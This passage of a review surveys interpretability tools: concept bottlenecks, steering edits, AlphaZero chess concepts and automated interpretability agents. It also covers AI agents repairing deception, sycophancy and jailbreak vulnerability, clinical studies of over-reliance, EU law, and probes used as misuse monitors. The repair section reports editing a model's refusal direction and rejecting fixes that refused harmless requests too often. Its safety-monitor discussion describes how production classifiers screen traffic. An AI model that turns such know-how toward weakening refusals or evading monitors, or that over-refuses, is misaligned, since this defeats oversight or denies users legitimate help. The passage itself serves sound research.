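For a robot with unfamiliar feet, all six foot concepts are correctly "absent", so the model cannot determine whether the feet are pointy, and correcting the concepts cannot add that information. An ordinary network without a bottleneck reached 88%, which is better than the bottleneck model would do even if a person corrected every discovered concept.

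The errors that remain after correction help identify the gap. Robots with unfamiliar feet make up 40% of the test set but, by these figures, about two thirds of these errors. Someone who looked through them would have a good chance of noticing the feet. The other third would be a distraction, since the model makes some errors even with the true concepts.

Another design, which gives each concept a vector instead of a single number, kept the missing information but made little use of it. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could use these vectors to tell with 99% accuracy whether the feet were pointy. Probes trained on robots with familiar feet were only 30–90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. This favours the argument from use, because the examples needed to find the direction came from the model's failures, not from the original training data.

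Another place to look for concepts is the unlabelled part of the autoencoder by Ding and colleagues. It had 36 features in their experiments, and they found meaningful ones by searching manually.

### Edits that succeed or fail for the wrong reason

A successful edit supports a direction only if a wrong direction would have been less likely to succeed. In terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × P(success | right direction) / P(success | wrong direction)

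Suppose a candidate direction has a 10% chance of being right, and a right direction would fix the errors 80% of the time. If the candidate fixes them, its chance of being right rises to 64% when wrong directions fix them 5% of the time, but only to 18% when wrong directions fix them 40% of the time. Pushing along random directions or other real features gives an estimate of how often wrong directions work. In the medical triage test, a random vector at strength 1 fixed slightly more missed hazards than the steering vector did, so the steering vector's fixes were no evidence that it was the right direction.

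Searching many candidates makes the problem worse. If wrong directions pass a test 5% of the time, 50 out of 1,000 would pass. A system that used these results to train its next search would learn from those 50 false discoveries unless it repeated the test on new cases.

An edit can raise a model's accuracy even when it removes a useful concept. In the robot example, a model's detector for knees did no better than chance, so the researchers forced the model to ignore knees. Accuracy before any corrections went up because the model no longer relied on the bad detector, even though knees did help determine a robot's type. When the researchers supplied the true values of all the concepts, the original model gained about 8 points and the edited model only 1 to 2.

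A failed correction can also be misleading. In one experiment, CLIP labelled the concepts automatically, and correcting all of them with the true values lowered a bottleneck model's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when the model's own concept scores were rounded to 0 or 1, which changed none of its yes-or-no answers. The model had been relying on leakage, meaning extra information carried in the exact scores, which any correction destroyed. A search that rejected the corrected concepts because of the drop would have discarded good ones.

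An edit to an ordinary network can also fail because it is too weak or because later layers counteract it. A failed edit is therefore evidence against a label only after the analyst has checked that it changed the intended quantity and that the change reached the output.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The best example of finding concepts without starting from human labels comes from chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its activations for concepts that people might not know but could learn.

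AlphaZero looks ahead by exploring possible continuations of a position. The researchers compared activations along the line of play it preferred with those along a line it judged worse, and looked for sparse directions that separated the two. The program's own search thus took the place of human labels. They then applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and trained it to match the full version's moves in positions that strongly showed the concept. They kept the concept if this student then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.
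- **Novelty.** They found the main directions of variation in activations from AlphaZero's games and from human games. A concept was novel if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates survived both filters. The teachability filter is similar to the argument from use, because it keeps a concept based on what another player can do with it, whether or not anyone can name it.

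Four grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42%, and 38% to 44%. The study also includes a concept that was not learned.

All four players improved, which is impressive at this level, but the percentages are consistent with only 12 or 16 puzzles per player in each round. If so, the smallest gain was a single puzzle. There was no comparison group of players who practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so it is hard to separate learning a particular concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The players also learned from examples, without a definition, so we can't tell from a better score what the direction means in words.

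Chess is also unusually favourable because the program can check the quality of a move by searching further ahead. Checking a lesion classifier's output requires biopsies or expert diagnoses.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) gives a reason to look beyond human concepts. In a chess-playing transformer with 270 million parameters, the researchers could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may use concepts that humans don't, or they may store the human ones in a form that the detection method misses.

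### Automated investigators

Someone still has to propose what a group of errors or a new direction represents. MAIA (Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent), which Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early attempt to automate this step. It is a language model that can process images and use tools to run experiments on another model. To investigate a neuron, it generates a hypothesis about what the neuron responds to, creates or edits images to test it, and revises it based on the results. The usual labelling pipelines work from existing examples instead of making new ones to test a particular hypothesis.

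A more recent approach trains a language model to answer questions about activations directly. The user passes it an activation from the model under study and asks, for example, whether that model believes the user is a doctor. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, describes three such decoders:

| Decoder | Approach | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA (2024) | Turns activations into answers in ordinary language | not given |
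| Activation Oracles (2025) | Extends the same training to a wider range of questions | about 1 million training examples |
| Predictive Concept Decoders (2025) | Compresses the activation to 16 active concepts, then predicts the model's behaviour from those alone | about 100 million tokens of web text |

Activation Oracles also work better than their predecessor on unfamiliar material, including fine-tuned versions of the original model. This helps with finding new problems, because fine-tuning often introduces them.

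These decoders can answer far more questions than a set of probes, but like probes, they may answer correctly by using information that the model never uses. They can also give a plausible guess when the activation contains little relevant information. Predictive Concept Decoders make this easier to check because each answer depends on at most 16 concepts, which an analyst can inspect. Barez objects that a flat list of concepts doesn't show how they combine, and that a decoder trained to predict well may produce explanations that sound right but don't help anyone catch mistakes.

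A decoder's answer is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test with an edit. If the answer is that the lesion classifier has detected a ruler, the analyst can remove the ruler from the photograph and check whether the decoder's answer and the diagnosis each change.

### Turning experts' corrections into lasting edits

In January 2026, Barez proposed a research agenda for a system that would connect these steps. An explanation would count as good if it helped an expert find an error, and a diagnosis would count as good if an edit based on it fixed the problem. The system would grow by collecting experts' corrections, while the decoders grow by training on more data.

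In his main example, a model attributes a patient's fatigue to iron deficiency because the deficiency is common in the patient's age group. The doctor replies that this assumption does not hold for the patient's subgroup. A software agent turns the reply into a hypothesis about the model's internals, locates the features involved, compares several kinds of edit and their predicted side effects, and makes the best edit permanent. It then reports what changed and checks that the model can still diagnose iron deficiency in other patients.

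Much of this depends on the expert being right. In another of Barez's examples, a patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. The system reports that the model has neglected jet lag, which Barez calls a more rational diagnosis, and it can steer the model towards jet lag in similar cases. But long flights can cause blood clots that travel to the lungs and produce these symptoms. An edit that made the model favour jet lag would address the reported problem but put later patients at risk.

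Corrections may help little even when their average accuracy is good. In *Measuring What Matters*, a simulated expert and a language model both answered about 80% of questions about the robots' concepts correctly. The expert's corrections gave the standard bottleneck model 42% of the improvement it got from perfect corrections. The language model's corrections gave it 11%, because the language model's mistakes were concentrated on knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. A system that learns from corrections should therefore record how reliable each source is on each concept.

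It is also unclear where the corrections would come from. Orgad and colleagues note that researchers currently get little feedback on interpretability methods from real deployments, partly because using the methods takes specialist knowledge. They consider targeted repairs promising but not yet fully practical. Barez's system would remove the need for specialist knowledge, but it would first have to work well enough for doctors to use it.

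### Repair guided by benchmarks

Automated repair can also start from a benchmark instead of an explanation. An early example, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), presents an agent that reduces safety failures by fine-tuning. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tests the idea on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief.

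For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, used it on a small language model for about 30 minutes, and received scores on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new result − original result) / (1 − original result)

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if the score on even one benchmark doesn't improve. The evaluation excluded methods that significantly reduced general ability.

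The top method for each of the ten problems also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. However, the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the human researchers submitted a single idea without seeing any results.

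The agents were free to choose any technique, and about 24% of their 1,601 methods used activation steering. Their methods for resisting jailbreaks also included editing the refusal direction. The best method for sycophancy steered a copy of the model away from sycophancy, then trained the model to imitate the copy. It closed 26.4% of the gap. When Chen and colleagues prohibited steering and several other techniques but still allowed the model to learn from an unaltered copy of itself, the best result was 18.7%. With ordinary fine-tuning on data of the agents' choice, the best result was 4.5%. Each figure comes from a single run, so it is uncertain how much steering contributed.

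A repair can score well on a benchmark and still be wrong, just as an edit can fix an error even when it uses the wrong concept direction. In a longer run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission achieved 48.0 on a combined safety score but was rejected because it refused harmless requests more often. The best acceptable submission scored 21.6. Of the 73 rejections in that run, 69 involved excessive refusal. Beyond some point, higher scores also brought no further improvement in simulated conversations designed to provoke deception, where the winning method did no better than one from the middle of the ranking.

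### What each approach costs

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person working the maximum eight hours on one idea. The $4 does not include the roughly 75 hours of GPU time the agents used to train 150 models, or the work of building and checking the benchmarks.

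Explanations take more of people's time. Reading an attribution graph for a single prompt takes one to two hours, which would cost $150 to $300 at $150 an hour, not counting the time to confirm the result. A dictionary has a large upfront cost, but analysts can reuse it for many problems in the same model.

For a known failure with good benchmarks, automated repair is therefore the better first choice, and it can use steering as one of its tools. Without a benchmark, the agents have nothing to optimise. Chen and colleagues suggest generating one automatically from a few examples of a new failure, but someone has to find those examples first. Internal evidence can help find them. For example, the toxic-persona feature was more active in models whose misbehaviour the main test questions had missed.

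## Putting the tools into decision-making systems

Suppose the corrected lesion classifier has passed its tests and a hospital wants to use it. Whether patients benefit now depends largely on the people and rules around the classifier. Doctors have to make better diagnoses with it than without it, and when a new fault appears, someone has to be legally allowed and able to fix it. The original correction also has to keep working as the software changes.

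### Decisions with concept explanations

*A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes IBUS, a system that estimates the probability of cancer from an ultrasound image and a radiologist's description of the lesion in standard terms, such as the type of margin. Eight radiologists judged 300 cases without the system, then judged them again more than two weeks later with its probability, its three most likely risk grades and a heatmap. On average, the share of cancers they detected rose from 67.9% to 74.0%, while the share of benign lesions they judged correctly stayed about the same (83.0% without the system and 83.6% with it).

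The study does not show how much the concepts contributed, because no group saw the system's answer without explanations. The radiologists changed 237 of their 2,400 risk grades. The paper reports 175 upgrades of malignant lesions, but its separate counts for junior and senior radiologists add up to 151, which is the figure that fits the total. If 151 is correct, 175 of the 237 changes were in the right direction and 62 were in the wrong one. The radiologists changed a grade only when they thought the heatmap highlighted a relevant region, but a heatmap can highlight a relevant region even when the network's answer is wrong.

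In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of concepts separately from that of the model's answer. In one experiment, 363 people recruited online classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In another, 342 people tried to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, and the bottleneck model, which used six concepts, was wrong on two of them. The researchers randomly assigned people to four kinds of help. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

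| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Answer only | 81 | 79 |
| Answer and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83 | 83 |

People who saw concepts did significantly better than people without help, but not significantly better than people who saw only the answer. The model alone was right on 80% of the items, two or three percentage points lower than the teams with concepts.

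The results for the model's mistakes are mixed. On the emails it misclassified, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer. On the sparrows it misclassified, people who could change the concepts were right 60% of the time, compared with about 69% for unaided people (calculated from their averages of 73% overall and 74% on the items the model got right). This difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that people followed some wrong answers despite seeing the concepts.

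About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. With sparrows, participants changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. With emails, where a concept such as "time pressure" is partly a matter of opinion, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones. Excluding the people who never changed a concept raised the group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the answer alone. This comparison favours the more engaged participants, although Bogani and colleagues point out that the same exclusion made no difference with emails.

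Changing concepts barely improved doctors' diagnoses in a smaller study, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025). Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin photographs, of which the model got seven right. Those who changed concepts were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the others. Of the 93 changes, 14 altered the model's answer. In a second experiment, 104 people played Blackjack. Seeing the concepts improved their decisions significantly, but changing the concepts did not.

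The doctors agreed with the model's first answer on 65.6% of the photographs for which they changed a concept and on 81.8% of the others. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that changing concepts helps people trust the model about as much as they should. But doctors are more likely to change a concept when they already disagree with the answer.

A larger study found a modest benefit from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with the AI's answers alone and 82.7% when it also gave explanations. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better and 20 did worse. Test order can affect such comparisons. In an earlier study that *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes, 116 dermatologists diagnosed the same lesions three times and always saw the explanations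 in the last round, so repetition could account for part of any improvement.

### Following wrong advice

An average can hide what happens when the AI is wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong suggestion from an AI. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Explanations don't reliably prevent this. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias.

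Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Only six used concept-based explanations, and about two thirds of the 51 studies involved ten clinicians or fewer. Of the 33 studies that measured whether clinicians understood the explanations, 25 reported a benefit. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong answers. Explanations helped in two of these, made matters worse in two, and had mixed or null results in the other two. Both studies in which explanations helped used explanations designed specifically to counter over-reliance, for example by presenting arguments for opposing diagnoses.

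Concept explanations also add a new kind of error, because a correct diagnosis can come with a wrong concept. A doctor who notices the wrong concept may then reject the diagnosis. *ReCAP* (2026) examines systems that pick a few concepts to justify each diagnosis. With the strongest existing method, 27% of the correct diagnoses rested on at least one wrong concept, compared with 9.6% for the paper's own method.

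A hospital should therefore run its own trial before it relies on the explanations. Some doctors should see only the classifier's answer, and others should see the concepts as well. The trial should include enough cases that the classifier gets wrong to report the results on those cases separately.

### Who can act on an explanation

Correcting a melanoma classifier that relies on rulers may take both a doctor who knows that rulers are irrelevant and an engineer who can change the classifier. Orgad and colleagues recommend that researchers state who could use their results, and describe what different groups need.

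| Who | What they might do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Select training data, remove a behaviour | Analysis of single examples, editing methods |
| Deployment engineers | Fix failures in one application | Explanations of errors |
| Domain experts, such as doctors | Check the model's reasoning | Explanations in the terms of their field |
| End users | Accept or override an answer | A short reason in plain words, simple controls |
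| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce rules | A summary of the whole system |

Most of the methods require access to a model's weights and activations. Safety concerns are often greatest for the most powerful models, but many of these are proprietary, so outsiders cannot examine them this way. For the same reason, a hospital that uses a lesion classifier through an online service could not even train a CAV.

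*InterVLS* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) offers a partial way around this. It detects concepts in images and trains a simple linear model to predict the original model's answers from those concepts. A user can then raise or lower a concept's influence without writing code. However, this changes only the linear model, not the original. The hospital could use InterVLS to collect evidence for a complaint to the vendor, but would still need the vendor to fix the original model.

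Researchers have weak incentives to close these gaps. According to Orgad and colleagues, researchers can publish a new interpretability method without showing any application, while reviewers may dismiss practical work as "merely engineering". Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were marked as not actionable enough by at least one reviewer. Doctors also have reason to be cautious, because they may be legally liable for mistakes.

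Orgad and colleagues want researchers to judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible, and they answer several objections. Some researchers defend curiosity-driven work because nobody can predict which findings will become useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that such work is valuable and ask only that the field also track its practical results. Others think safety is the only legitimate goal and worry that insights from interpretability will also help make models more capable. Orgad and colleagues prefer a goal that includes both safety and performance.

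The most serious objection for a hospital is that these methods may not work better than simpler ones. Orgad and colleagues concede that many lines of research still lack evidence that they do. A hospital can reasonably wait for that evidence, even if a research funder shouldn't. Useful methods also still need tests of whether their explanations are faithful, because an edit can help for the wrong reason.

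### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires providers to design each system so that the people overseeing it can notice malfunctions, remain aware of the risk of over-reliance, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system.

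Neither article requires concept directions or any other particular method. Basu and colleagues argue that such rules assume interpretability can correct errors as well as detect them. They read too much into Article 14, because a doctor who overrides a wrong diagnosis is exercising oversight even if nobody edits the model. The studies of over-reliance are more relevant to Article 14, since a doctor can't override an error she doesn't notice.

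Article 86 gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision significantly affects someone in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers credit scoring and emergency triage, for example, but not systems that count as high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product such as a medical device. A patient could therefore not use Article 86 to demand an explanation from a hospital that uses the lesion classifier as a medical device.

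In July 2026, the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI, giving organisations more time to prepare. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

EU data protection law already gives people a right to information about automated credit decisions. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on this right in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A customer had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check, and the court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had actually used her personal data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to say how far different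 personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

A person affected by a decision may learn more from counterfactual tests on the input than from a list of internal concepts. Suppose a lender finds that the direction "unstable income" lowered an applicant's score. The applicant still doesn't know which of her data activated that direction. The lender could change the data, for instance by replacing two recent jobs with one, and run the model again to see whether it would have approved her. Concept directions can help the lender choose which data to change.

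### Whether an edited model is the one that was assessed

Editing a model after regulators or assessors have checked it can change its answers. The AI Act calls a change a substantial modification if it was not planned for in the original assessment and affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or if it alters the intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. A hospital that makes such a change to someone else's system can also take on the legal duties of a provider. The definition applies to the whole AI system, so steering could count as a substantial modification even though it does not change the weights.

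The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan together with its device. The plan must describe the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. The AI Act also allows for changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the initial assessment.

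For the lesion classifier, a plan might allow the manufacturer to remove the influence of measuring tools and pen marks, but not of any feature that doctors use to diagnose melanoma. It could require that an edit cause the classifier to miss no more than 1% of the cancers it previously detected. If the edited classifier still detects all of 300 such cancers, the manufacturer can be about 95% confident that the edit meets this limit. The manufacturer should also compare each new version with the one that the FDA originally authorised, because small losses could otherwise add up unnoticed.

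Such a plan could not easily cover a system that permanently edits the model after each doctor's correction, as Barez proposes, because nobody knows in advance what the doctors will say. The manufacturer could instead collect the corrections, test them together and release those that fall within the plan as a new version. This is slower, but it prevents one doctor's mistake from immediately affecting every patient.

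### Delay, updates and rollback

Most of the edits themselves take little computation. In a language model with 8 billion parameters, each token requires about 8 billion multiplications. If the activation has 4,096 numbers, a linear probe adds 4,096 multiplications. Steering with a fixed vector adds similarly little computation.

Dictionaries need more computation than probes. The encoder of an SAE with 131,072 features needs 4,096 × 131,072 multiplications per token, or about 537 million. Using it at one layer of a model like Llama 3.1 8B adds about 7% to the model's total computation. Using a dictionary of this size at all 32 layers would add about 17 billion multiplications and roughly triple the total. If the organisation needs only one feature, many SAE designs let it compute that feature's strength alone, which takes about as much computation as a probe. A correction that reruns the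 later layers also delays the answer, but only for inputs that trigger it.

Updates to the model are a greater danger because they can break a correction without affecting the model's accuracy. Suppose the hospital receives a retrained lesion classifier in which the second coordinate of the activation and its weight have both changed sign. The two changes cancel, so every unedited score stays the same. Case A, the benign lesion with a ruler, now has the activation (1.7, −1.6). The old edit, which measures the ruler with v = (0, 1.25) and removes it along r = (0.6, 0.8), now gets a measurement of −2. It therefore adds 2r to the activation, giving (2.9, 0) and a score of 0.9. The lesion is again classified as malignant, whereas before the update the same edit lowered the score to −1.5.

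Real updates change activations less neatly, and some directions still work afterwards. OpenAI's researchers used a dictionary from the original GPT-4o to find useful features in fine-tuned versions. Even so, an organisation should retest every direction after each update, using a fixed set of inputs, some with the concept and some without. It should check both the reading and the effect of the edit. New cameras or patient groups can also shift the readings without any update, so the hospital should monitor the average reading in daily use.

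Logs make it possible to investigate failures. For each case, the log should record the versions of the model and the edit, the concept reading, whether the edit was active, the answer with and without it, and the doctor's decision. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and organisations that use these systems generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. Rolling back a faulty edit does not correct earlier diagnoses, so the hospital needs the logs to find the patients whose diagnoses depended on the edit.

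### Agents that play games and control robots

Concept bottlenecks have also exposed shortcuts in agents that learn by trial and error. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games from a list of objects and the relations between them, such as distances and speeds. Their agent for Pong, a simple form of table tennis, relied on the position of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's. The opponent's program makes its paddle follow the ball, so the paddle's height predicts the ball's.

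Ordinary deep-learning agents also played well in the standard game but failed when the researchers hid the opponent. Once the researchers removed the opponent from the bottleneck agent's list of concepts and retrained the agent, it could play without seeing the opponent. The bottleneck made the problem easy to diagnose and fix, but Pong has only three moving objects and an automatic score. A kitchen robot has to deal with many more objects, and nobody can list all the relevant relations beforehand.

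In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Häon, Stocking and colleagues steered models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. They found neurons whose output weights favour words such as "fast" or "up", and changed the activations of those neurons while the robot was moving. This altered the speed and direction of movements in simulations and on a real robot arm, without further training.

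The experiment shows that concepts linked to words can influence physical actions, but controlling a movement is easier than making it safe. A slower arm may hit things less hard but also drop an object or block a person's way. Every movement changes the next camera image, so a small side effect can grow over many steps. Tests of robot steering therefore need to cover whole tasks and count collisions as well as successes. Corrections must also be fast, since a robot that chooses ten actions per second has a tenth of a second for each.

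Changing the training data avoids this time limit. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which researchers used influence functions to find harmful demonstrations in a robot's training data and achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. The method works without anyone naming the concept that made a demonstration harmful, but it can't correct a robot during a task.

### Flagging cases for a person

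A more modest use of concept directions is to flag doubtful cases and leave the decision to a person. The hospital could run the lesion classifier with and without the ruler correction and alert a doctor whenever the two answers differ. In Case A, the score changes from 1.3 to −1.5, so a doctor would look at the photograph. The two cancers, Cases B and C, are classified as malignant both ways, so they trigger no alert. A faulty correction may cause unnecessary reviews or miss a case, but it cannot change a diagnosis by itself.

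Zhong and colleagues propose a similar check for breast ultrasound. IBUS estimates a risk grade and a probability of cancer separately, so it can flag lesions with a low grade but a high probability, or the reverse. After the researchers excluded these lesions, no cancers remained in the lowest predicted grade. They acknowledge that this result does not show the check would prevent errors in practice.

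The triage study by Basu and colleagues also supports flagging, because a probe was much better at recognising hazards than steering was at correcting the model's answers. Suppose a similar probe detects 90% of hazards and raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless messages. If 60 of 1,000 patient messages described hazards, the probe would flag 54 of them, along with 47 harmless messages. A nurse who spent three minutes on each flagged message would need about five hours, and the probe would miss six hazards. The probe has to meet these rates on new patients, and the hospital has to decide whether the reviews are worth the time.

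AI companies already use probes as alarms on a large scale, mainly against misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, reports that the work informed the use of probes in public versions of Gemini. Earlier types of probe that worked on short texts often failed on long ones, so the researchers designed new types and trained them on more varied examples. Combining probes with a language model used as a second judge gave the best balance of accuracy and computation.

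Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) also screens all traffic with a first check that uses little computation, then sends suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more. Together with linear probes, this took about one-fortieth of the computation needed to run a full classifier on every exchange. The system refused only 0.05% of requests in ordinary use. These results show that companies can run probes on a large service with little computation. However, they come from automatic blocking of dangerous requests, so they provide little evidence about whether alarms help doctors.

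People can rely too much on alarms, just as they do on diagnoses. A doctor may look less carefully at cases without an alarm, and if most alarms are false, she may start to dismiss them. It may help if she records her own diagnosis before she sees the classifier's answer or the reason for the alarm. *Beyond AI advice* supports combining independent human and AI judgements in this way. With her first diagnosis on record, the hospital can also measure how often the alarm changed her mind and whether the change was right.
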